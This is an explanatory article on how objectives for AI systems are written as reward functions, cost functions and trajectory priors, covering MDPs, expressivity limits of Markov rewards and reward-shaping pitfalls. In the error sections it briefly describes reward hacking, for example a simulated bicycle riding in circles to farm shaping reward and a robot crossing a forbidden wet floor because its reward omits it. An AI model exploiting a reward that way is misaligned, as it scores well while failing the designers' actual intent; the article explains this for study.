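# Reward functions, cost functions and trajectory priors as ways of stating AI objectives

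## What it means to write down an objective for an AI system

An objective for an AI system is a formal statement of what the system should achieve, precise enough for an algorithm to compare one way of behaving with another. Designers write objectives in several formats. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the system should maximise the expected total. A cost function also assigns numbers, which the system should minimise or keep under a stated limit. A trajectory prior is a probability distribution over whole courses of behaviour, describing either conduct the system should stay close to or outcomes it should bring about. Real systems often combine these formats. For example, the usual method of training a chatbot on human feedback uses both a learned reward and a prior.

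### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving one square east. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the complete sequence of states and actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is each new fragment of a word, and a trajectory is one full output.

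The robot has two routes. The wet route takes 4 steps and crosses a wet floor; the dry route takes 8 steps and goes around it. The reward is 10 for delivery and −1 for each step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so the wet route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the dry route returns 10 − 8 = 2. If we consider only policies that always deliver and waste no steps, we can describe each policy by its probability p of taking the wet route. Its expected return is then 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p.

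Many objectives also *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps later counts γᵏ times as much. One can read γ as the chance that the task continues for another step. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, but it can also change which behaviour scores best. At γ = 0.9, the dry route would return about −0.9 and the other route about 3.9, so a robot that could score zero by staying in the depot would do better to stay than to take the dry route.

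*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. A robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5, and each move from position x costs x + 1. Without discounting, the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and pushing against the wall at 0 forever is worse because every step adds 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless pushing costs only 10 in total and the trip costs 11.4, so a robot following the optimal policy never reaches position 5. The delivery robot's task always ends, and its returns of 6 and 2 are undiscounted (γ = 1).

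Researchers combine these parts into a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, written (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and I is the distribution of starting states. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a state as "a sufficient summary of the past". If the floor grew more slippery with every crossing, the state would have to include the number of crossings as well as the robot's position.

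A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Together with the environment it fixes the probability of every trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …):

P(ξ) = I(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The return of the trajectory, and the expected return of the policy, are

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

J(π) = E[G(ξ)], the average of G over trajectories drawn from P.

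J can also be calculated from the *occupancy measure* m(s, a, s′), which is the expected number of times a policy makes a given transition, with later visits discounted. J(π) is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward multiplied by its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same score under every reward function of this kind, even if they look very different as rules.

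### An objective as a ranking of policies

The MDP components S, A, T and I describe the environment, while R and γ describe what somebody wants from it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates the two, defining an objective as anything that ranks the policies in a given environment. The ranking must cover every pair of policies and be transitive, and it may include ties. The reward above meets this definition because it ranks one delivery policy over another whenever the first has the larger p.

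This definition is deliberately broad. It lets Subramani and colleagues compare rewards with limits, logical formulas and other formats, 17 in all, by asking which rankings of policies each can produce. That set of rankings is a format's *expressivity*. (The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds in effect that rewards are expressive enough for every goal.) A weaker requirement would be that the objective rank the right policy first. Subramani and colleagues prefer the full ranking because training often fails to find the best policy. If training stops at the fifth best, it matters whether the objective ranks that policy above the five-hundredth.

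### The form of an objective and its meaning

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward function is a piece of notation whose meaning is the preference over policies it refers to. They borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics, where "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two formulas that rank all policies the same way state the same goal even if their numbers differ.

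Doubling the delivery rewards is the simplest change that preserves the ranking of the routes. At 20 for delivery and −2 per step, they return 12 and 4. A less obvious case is *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state, for instance a higher one nearer the customer, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each transition's reward. The robot then gains reward for every step closer and loses it for every step back. Over a trajectory the additions cancel except at the two ends, so if Φ is zero at the finish, they shift every policy's score by the same amount. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Without a matching penalty for slower days, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving.

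Other seemingly harmless edits can also change the ranking. Suppose the designer, preferring positive numbers, adds 2 to the reward for every step. Each step then earns 1 instead of losing 1, so the wet route returns 14 and the dry route 18, which puts the dry route ahead. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant would not change the ranking, because every policy would receive it equally often.

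*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem of Skalse and Abate that gives an exact test for whether two reward functions are equivalent. In a given environment, two reward functions order the policies identically if and only if one can be converted into the other by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution among the possible next states. Redistribution moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

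The choice of form matters even when two ways of stating an objective mean the same thing. Abel and Ho observe that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan from because one can start by thinking of a dish. Rewards that depend only on the latest transition have a similar advantage, because standard algorithms can work out their consequences step by step. Human judges may also find it easier to supply the numbers for one form than for another.

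### One wish in three formats

The delivery reward omits the building owner's preference that the robot keep off the wet floor. The expected return, 2 + 4p, is highest when the robot crosses that floor every time. The owner's preference can be written down in at least three ways.

A penalty subtracts w from the reward whenever the robot crosses the wet floor, so the wet route returns 6 − w. The *penalty coefficient* w sets the exchange rate between crossings and steps, so w = 3 makes one crossing as bad as three extra steps. To choose w, the owner has to know how bad a crossing is compared with extra steps.

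The owner can state the objective as a limit by leaving the reward unchanged and adding a cost function that counts 1 for each crossing and 0 for everything else. The expected number of crossings per delivery, which here is p, must be at most d, the *constraint level*. This gives a small constrained decision process, which ranks the policies that meet the limit by return and excludes the rest. The owner has to decide how often a crossing is tolerable instead of what it is worth.

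An objective stated as a *prior* starts from a description of normal conduct, here that 5% of deliveries take the wet route and 95% the dry one. The figures might come from the records of human couriers. The objective then rewards the robot for return and penalizes it for straying from this distribution, with the penalty weighted by β, the *temperature*. The usual measure of straying is the *KL divergence*. If a policy gives trajectory ξ the probability P(ξ) and the prior gives it Q(ξ), the divergence is the average, under P, of the natural logarithm of P(ξ)/Q(ξ), measured in nats. A robot that always took the wet route would have a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, and one that always took the dry route would have a divergence of about 0.05 nats.

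All three formulations come from the same English sentence, "avoid the wet floor", but they do not in general rank the policies the same way. Under a cost limit of d = 0.05, a robot that crosses the wet floor on 4% of deliveries meets the limit and one that crosses on 6% violates it. Under a prior that sets the normal crossing rate at 5%, both robots depart slightly from normal, and a large enough reward could justify a much larger departure. The English sentence alone is not enough to determine which formulation the owner had in mind.

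### Where the formats come from

Control engineers usually state objectives as costs to be minimised. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, date modern optimal control to the 1950s, when Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming and Lev Pontryagin developed his maximum principle. The typical problem was to steer a rocket to its target using the least fuel. Engineers had a target state to reach and physical quantities to economise on, and a standard cost function still has one term for distance from the target and another for control effort.

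The word "reward" came from Edward Thorndike's and B. F. Skinner's psychological studies of how animals learn. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace how "reinforcement" entered the engineering literature in the 1960s and how a field of trial-and-error learning grew around it, building on Bellman's equations.

Rewards and costs are nearly interchangeable mathematically. Georgiev and colleagues prove that, for any objective that is linear in the stepwise costs, a policy minimises total cost exactly when it maximises total reward, where each reward is the negative of the corresponding cost. The two terms differ more in how people use them. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. Reinforcement learning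 researchers usually ask it to run as fast as possible, while control engineers would have its joints track a reference movement. Georgiev and colleagues complain that rewards tend to be invented to "motivate" a robot, and they want costs that stand for time, energy or money. Their complaint could apply to the delivery example, because a step can stand for a second but no instrument measures w.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher on learning from human feedback, adds preferences as a third stage after costs and rewards in his newsletter Interconnects. Engineers chose cost functions as explicit formulas. Rewards are looser signals that come from an environment or a game. Preferences are looser still, because a function can only approximate them from data about people's choices. Lambert thinks each stage added uncertainty, so the resulting systems are more like best attempts than solutions. His progression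 oversimplifies the chronology, since Thorndike was writing about reward well before Bellman wrote about cost, but it describes well how much a designer knows about the numbers in the objective.

Priors have a separate origin in probabilistic inference, the theory of drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence. Rudolf Kalman noticed that his equations for estimating the state of a noisy linear system had the same structure as the equations for controlling one. As *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (2021) recounts, Emanuel Todorov and others later extended the correspondence well beyond linear systems. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) went further and treated the control itself as a probability distribution over future trajectories and its cost as a KL divergence, so that actions can be chosen by the same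 calculation used to infer what happened.

### Errors, learned objectives and checking

A *specification error* is a difference between the behaviour an objective favours and the behaviour its author wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a stated reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true, unwritten objective would give. Doubling every number preserves that order, so it isn't an error, but leaving out the wet floor is one, even though 10 and −1 may be good values for deliveries and steps.

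This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the system scores well on the stated reward but fails at what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) stresses that systems often do this by optimising the objective exactly as its designers wrote it. The robot that splashes across the floor on every trip, for example, is optimising its reward as written.

For many tasks, nobody can write the rule. There is no formula for what makes one answer to a question better than another, so developers train a network to predict people's judgements. Such a network is called a *reward model*, or a *cost model* if it predicts how harmful or undesirable people would find something. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick describe the usual procedure for language models, in which crowdworkers compare pairs of texts and the reward model learns from the pooled comparisons to rate any text. The developers then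 optimise the language model against those ratings. Someone writing a reward by hand can choose the wrong rule, but a learned reward can also be wrong because the model mispredicts sound judgements or accurately predicts hasty ones. Lambert points out that preferences also change over time, so every measurement of them carries some error.

*Checkability* is how well a person or program can use the stated objective and the system's behaviour to test whether the system does what its author meant. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets the most demanding standard, which requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can audit.

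Most checking is simpler. The building's owner can count the crossings in the robot's log. If the objective was a limit, she divides the count by the number of deliveries and compares the result with d. If it was a penalty, she can count crossings just as easily, but the objective contains no frequency to compare the result with, so she has to ask whoever chose w what they expected. A prior gives a frequency, 5%, but doesn't specify how far the robot may depart from it.

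## Which goals a reward function can and cannot express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) notes that if this is right, and if the computer scientist John McCarthy was right to define intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. The hypothesis also matters to a designer with one particular goal, who wants to know whether any reward function can express it before spending weeks adjusting rewards.

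Which goals a reward function can express depends on what counts as expressing a goal. If the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, it can express almost any goal. For any rule that picks one action in each state, a reward of 1 when the robot follows the rule and 0 otherwise makes that rule optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the problem "rather trivial" and, like Subramani and colleagues, mainly use the stricter test of ranking all policies correctly. Most of the results concern *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the latest transition, as the delivery robot's reward does.

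### Goals that depend on a combination of choices

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a test of intermediate strictness. The designer names a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the set if all of them tie for the best score and every other policy scores lower. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in score as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Even though the test considers only deterministic policies, some sets have no Markov reward under either version.

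Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip each morning and one each afternoon. The owner wants exactly one of these trips to cross the wet floor and doesn't mind which. The state records the time of day but not the route the robot took earlier. There are four deterministic policies, WW, WD, DW and DD, where the first letter gives the morning route (wet or dry) and the second the afternoon route. The owner accepts only WD and DW.

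Afternoon follows morning whichever route the robot takes, so each trip adds its own amount to the score. Write a for the morning's reward and b for the afternoon's, with any discount already included:

V(WD) = a(W) + b(D) and V(DW) = a(D) + b(W)

V(WW) = a(W) + b(W) and V(DD) = a(D) + b(D)

Both lines contain the same four numbers, so V(WD) + V(DW) = V(WW) + V(DD). If the two acceptable policies, WD and DW, each beat the other two, the left-hand sum would be larger, but the two sums are always equal. Under the original reward, WD and DW score 8 and 8, while WW and DD score 12 and 4, and both pairs add up to 16. The same equality shows that no reward can favour WW and DD over the mixed policies.

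Abel and colleagues call this the XOR case, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They report that it remains inexpressible even when actions affect which state comes next, and for any discount factor. One step in their proofs suggests why. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the score. Getting from WD to DW requires changing the action in two states, so the path passes through WW or DD, which would then score at least as well as WD, an acceptable policy.

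On a grid where the state is the robot's position, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" if any of the four directions is equally acceptable. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, using 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They tested each set with a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The program only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. This method is efficient if rewards can take any real value, but Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with a finite set of reward values is NP-hard.

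The main theorem, from 2021, is that some environments have an inexpressible set. Not every environment does: with one state and two actions, for example, a reward exists for every possible set. Abel and Ho later restated the theorem informally, as if it applied to every environment.

The XOR case is also easy to repair by adding the morning's route to the state, because the afternoon reward can then depend on that route. The limit therefore applies to a reward *combined with a particular description of the state*, and a designer who controls the description can often avoid it. The difficulty is knowing in advance which parts of the past the goal depends on.

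### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the goal's owner always prefers the gamble it produces. This definition alone excludes some of the sets of policies that Abel and colleagues found inexpressible, those in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

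Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, published in the 1940s. Suppose the owner is comparing a dry-route delivery, a wet-route delivery and no delivery.

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes dry at least as much as wet, and wet at least as much as no delivery, she likes dry at least as much as no delivery.
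- *Independence*: if she prefers dry to wet, she also prefers a coin toss between dry and no delivery to the same toss between wet and no delivery, however the coin is weighted.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks them dry, wet, no delivery, then some gamble between dry and no delivery is exactly as good to her as wet for certain.

Continuity allows preferences to be expressed as numbers. If a dry delivery has a utility of 1 and no delivery has a utility of 0, then a wet delivery has a utility of 0.7 when the owner is indifferent between a guaranteed wet delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of a dry delivery and a 30% chance of none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u for which the better gamble always has the higher average u. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary.

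A utility for whole histories yields a reward at once: after each transition, pay the amount by which it raised u. But that payment can depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for a transition t followed by A. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires each transition to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

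u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two prospects may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it, and the shrinking factor must be the same for every pair.

Suppose t is a minute's wait in the depot, with γ(t) = 1, and the owner is offered two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads means a wait and then a dry delivery, and tails means an immediate wet delivery. In the second, heads means a wait and then a wet delivery, and tails means an immediate dry delivery. Both gambles give the same chances of a wait, a dry delivery and a wet delivery, and they differ only in which delivery the wait delays. The axiom therefore requires the owner to be indifferent between them, however much she prefers dry deliveries. If γ(t) were 0.5, the axiom would require her to be indifferent when the coin had a two-thirds chance of landing heads.

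The familiar formula for return follows in one step. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call u(t) the reward r(t). Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which is the reward now plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount represent it in this way. They have also published a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

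The discount in this theorem may vary between transitions. It could be 1 while the parcel is on its way and 0 at the moment of delivery, so that later rewards don't count. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single constant discount γ, so a preference can satisfy all five axioms and still have no reward function that expresses it with a constant γ.

The theorem also explains the problem with the XOR goal. The owner prefers a dry afternoon after a wet morning and a wet afternoon after a dry one. The difference in utility between a dry afternoon and a wet one, taken alone, is a single number, and multiplying it by factors of zero or more cannot make it positive after one kind of morning and negative after the other.

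### Several objectives, risk and possibility

XOR is a toy example, but Skalse and Abate examined three families of goals that people have in practice and found that Markov rewards express almost none of the goals in each.

One family of goals combines several objectives. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an automated taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate prove that if each objective has its own reward function, a single reward can rank policies as the combined goal requires only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so. A single reward therefore cannot express the goal of putting safety first and using punctuality only to break ties. It also cannot express the goal of judging the taxi by whichever objective is going worst, or of maximising one objective subject to a limit on another, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every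 policy already meets.

The delivery robot shows how a limit differs from a weight. With a penalty of w for each wet crossing, the expected return is 2 + (4 − w)p, where p is the probability of taking the wet route. This is linear in p, so the best p is 1 if w is below 4 and 0 if w is above 4, and every p ties if w is exactly 4. If the owner wants the highest return before the penalty with at most 5% of trips on the wet floor, the best p is 0.05. No value of w makes the expected return peak there.

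Markov rewards also cannot, in general, express caution about risk. Many people would rather have a certain reward of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model such caution by passing the payoff through a concave function, one that flattens as the payoff grows. But if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then the returns under one are the returns under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. A new reward function therefore cannot keep that order and make the returns a curved function of the original ones. The designer may have more freedom in a particular environment. Each of the delivery robot's routes leads straight to the finish, so one could replace the returns of 6 and 2 with any other pair of numbers. But the new reward would be tailored to that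 building and might produce different behaviour in another.

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the objective is the average total minus more than twice the variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A policy without access to the first number cannot follow this plan.

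Goals in the last family, which Skalse and Abate call *modal*, concern what the system could do, whether or not it does it. A robot with the goal "always be able to return to the depot" need never return, as long as it could. For any one building, a suitable reward function exists, but the designer has to find every state from which the robot cannot return, such as being behind a door that locks itself, and attach a penalty to each. No single reward function works for all buildings, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. Modal goals are useful when a system trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, because avoiding places from which an accident is *possible* leaves some margin if the danger is greater there than in the simulator.

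### Seventeen formats compared

Other formats avoid some of these limits. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formats and proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first format can express every ranking of policies that the second can in every finite environment. They considered only policies that choose actions based on the current state.

Five of the formats are incomparable, meaning each can express some ranking that none of the other four can. The table uses the delivery robot to illustrate what they can and cannot express.

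| Format | How it scores a policy | A goal it can state and a Markov reward cannot | Something it cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, where rewards can depend on a finite memory | Exactly one wet trip a day | That any chance of a crossing, however small, is as bad as crossing every time |
| Temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the trajectory is true | Never cross, in a job without end | A strict order of three routes |
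| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Run no risk of a permanent breakdown | A preference about the first week only |
| Regularised reward | Expected return minus a function of the action probabilities | Use both routes equally often | Exactly one wet trip a day |
| Function of expected return | Any function applied to the expected return | Reach 50%, then be indifferent | That an even mix on both daily trips is the single best policy |

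Even a reward that gives an arbitrary number to each complete trajectory and scores a policy by the average cannot express the 50% goal. This kind of reward includes Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal logic and limit averages as special cases. Under the 50% goal, the owner wants the dry route on at least half of all trips and is indifferent beyond that. If q is the probability of the dry route, the score is q × f(dry) + (1 − q) × f(wet), another straight line. To put q = 0.5 above q = 0.4, the line must rise, and then it also puts 0.6 above 0.5, though the owner is indifferent between them. Applying the threshold after taking the average solves the problem, with a score of 1 if q is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

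Temporal logic, in which formulas use words such as "always" and "eventually", has a different weakness, which is that a formula can only be true or false of a trajectory. In a deterministic environment a deterministic policy produces exactly one trajectory, so its score is 1 or 0, and among any three such policies at least two must tie. A formula therefore cannot rank routes of 4, 6 and 8 steps by length, whereas a reward of −1 per step can. However, temporal logic can give very different scores to policies that are almost the same, which a discounted reward cannot do. Under "never cross", a robot that never crosses scores 1. In a job without end, a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing on each trip will eventually cross, so it scores 0, the same as a robot that crosses every time. Under a discounted reward, such a small change in the policy would change the score only a little.

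Regularised objectives can express more goals than reward functions because they depend on the policy's probabilities as well as its actions. At each step they subtract αF(π) from the reward, where F is a function of the policy's action probabilities and α is a fixed weight. Suppose a robot chooses between two routes that earn the same reward, taking the first with probability p, and F is (p − ½)². The score is then highest when the robot picks each route half the time. A reward on trajectories cannot single out that policy, because expected reward is linear in p and so cannot have a unique maximum between 0 and 1. A penalty for deviating from a prior is also a nonlinear function of p.

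Two papers from 2025 extend reward machines. A standard reward machine has finitely many memory states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. For example, it could not enforce "never more wet trips than dry ones so far" over an endless job. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* replaces the machine with a richer monitoring language and trains agents on tasks that need such memory. Standard machines also output fixed rewards, so they cannot represent noisy ones, such as the varying value of mined ore. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* removes this restriction. The change matters for learning a machine from noisy data, but it does not affect how policies rank, because replacing each noisy reward with its average leaves every expected return the same.

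Abel and Ho list eleven "goal languages" and rate eight of them, including average reward, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives, temporal logic and reward-producing programs, as more expressive than Markov rewards. That rating is sometimes too generous by the ranking test. Average reward, for example, can express some goals that a Markov reward cannot, but it also fails to express some that a Markov reward can.

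### Whether the inexpressible goals are reasonable

A defender of plain rewards could reply that a goal that breaks the axioms is not worth stating. Subramani and colleagues point out that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, and policies matter only through the trajectories they produce, any ranking that a reward on trajectories cannot express must break continuity or independence. So they wonder whether more expressive formats would add much.

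Bowling and colleagues show that limits break both axioms, and the delivery robot is a simple example. With a limit of 5%, the owner prefers always taking the dry route to always taking the wet one. Now suppose that 95% of trips must use the dry route and she chooses the route only for the other 5%. Sending those trips over the wet floor stays within the limit and raises the average return from 2 to 2.2, so she now prefers the wet route. This reversal violates independence, because the other 95% of trips are the same whichever route she chooses.

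It is hard to call her irrational, though, if she has promised an insurer that at most 5% of trips will cross the wet floor and is using up that allowance. She cares about the rate of crossings, which is a property of the policy rather than of any single trip. She could satisfy the first four axioms by treating a whole year of trips as one history and giving each possible year a utility. But this would violate the fifth axiom, because the reward for today's trip would depend on how many crossings the robot had already made.

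The objection is much weaker against goals that break only the fifth axiom. Wanting one wet trip a day is coherent, and so is the economists' form of caution about risk. Both have a utility function over histories and lack a Markov reward only because the state omits something relevant. Completeness is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable at all. The ranking test assumes they are, since it requires every pair of policies to have an order.

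### What expressivity leaves out

An expressive format can still be useless in practice. The most expressive format in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues is a list of all policies in order of preference, which can express any objective but which nobody could write down. The formats ranked just below it combine many reward functions. To reach their full expressive power, they need one reward function for every conceivable transition, or 40,000 for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how hard each format is to optimise, but they suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable in general.

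Standard algorithms suit Markov rewards best, but some alternatives can also be learned. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constraints, strict priorities among objectives, risk and some modal goals. They also suggest a general method for handling several objectives, which is to use gradient ascent on the overall score if it is a smooth function of the separate expected returns.

Expressivity also doesn't measure how quickly a system learns. Abel and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. They named two very cautious policies as acceptable and computed a reward from them. With this reward, a standard learning algorithm soon found one of the two policies. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its performance levelled off slightly below theirs. The comparison gives the computed reward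 an advantage, because its designers had to know the right policies already.

It is also unclear how much a designer loses by using a plain reward to approximate a goal it cannot express. Skalse and Abate list bounding the worst-case loss as an open problem. For the delivery robot with its 5% limit, any penalty above 4 keeps it off the wet floor entirely and reduces its average return by only 0.2, while any penalty below 4 makes it cross the wet floor on every trip.

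## How errors enter a written reward function

A designer can also make a mistake when a reward function can express the goal. Suppose the building's owner does want a fixed penalty for each wet crossing and only has to choose the right number. The delivery robot will cross the wet floor on every trip if she picks 3.9 and on none if she picks 4.1.

The size of the loss depends on the true weight. If a crossing is really as bad as 4.1 extra steps, the robot with a penalty of 3.9 loses only 0.1 per delivery, because the owner is almost indifferent between the routes. If a crossing is as bad as 20 extra steps, the same robot loses 16 per delivery. A trial run may not reveal the larger error. In a building where the dry route is only two steps longer than the wet one, penalties of 3.9 and 20 both keep the robot dry, so the owner would see correct behaviour and might use the wrong penalty in the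 next building.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe how designers get stuck this way, correcting the behaviour in one environment and breaking it in another. They propose that the designer write a separate reward for each environment. A program treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward, assuming that designers tend to choose numbers that produce good behaviour in the environment they are working on. Suppose the owner picks a weight of 5 in the original building, which keeps the robot dry, and 6 in a building with a seven-step detour, where the robot crosses. The program can infer that the true weight probably lies between 4 and 7.

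In user studies with grid navigation and a robot arm, this method took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 69.8% smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The 30 participants in the grid study were trying to reproduce a path the researchers had shown them, so the study measured how well people tune weights when they already know what the right behaviour looks like.

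Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many researchers never have to specify a reward because they work on benchmarks with ready-made ones. In practical projects, the choice of reward can decide success or failure.

### Shaping rewards and loops

A reward for final success alone can be hard to learn from, because a system that starts by acting at random may almost never succeed. Designers therefore often add *shaping rewards* for signs of progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a short path to a goal worth 100, where each step subtracts 1. The designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by doing this forever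 than by reaching the goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer that earns extra reward for getting the ball, because those rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

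Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping, which adds the change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to each transition's reward, avoids such loops. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in the middle cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀).

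For the delivery robot, let Φ be −3 times the shortest distance to the customer. The depot is four steps away, so its potential is −12, and every completed delivery gains 12 in total. The wet route's return rises from 6 to 18 and the dry route's from 2 to 14, so the difference is still 4. On the bicycle's path, a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward also subtracts 3 for each step back. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the shaping.

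Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may change which policy is best. Because the potential-based form leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, it also preserves any mistake in the original reward. If the owner left the wet floor out of the reward, a well-chosen potential helps the robot learn to cross it sooner.

Choosing a helpful potential requires some knowledge of the task. The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. It would leave the algorithm very little to learn, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need for the algorithm. In one grid experiment, Ng and colleagues estimated them by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, because each move succeeded 80% of the time.

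### How well people write rewards

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without training are better at describing the result they want than at assigning numbers. The study had 30 participants recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen of the participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video they wrote a goal, which was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward, which was a table of scores for taking certain actions while certain facts were true.

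Only 8 of the 45 goals (17.8%) were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 rewards (46.7%). The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that were true only partway through. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down at the end, which makes the goal unachievable. A reward can give points for such a stage without this problem. The scoring also favoured rewards slightly, because a reward counted as correct even if it also allowed behaviour not shown in the video, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. If those rewards had been counted as wrong, 37.8% of the rewards would have been correct.

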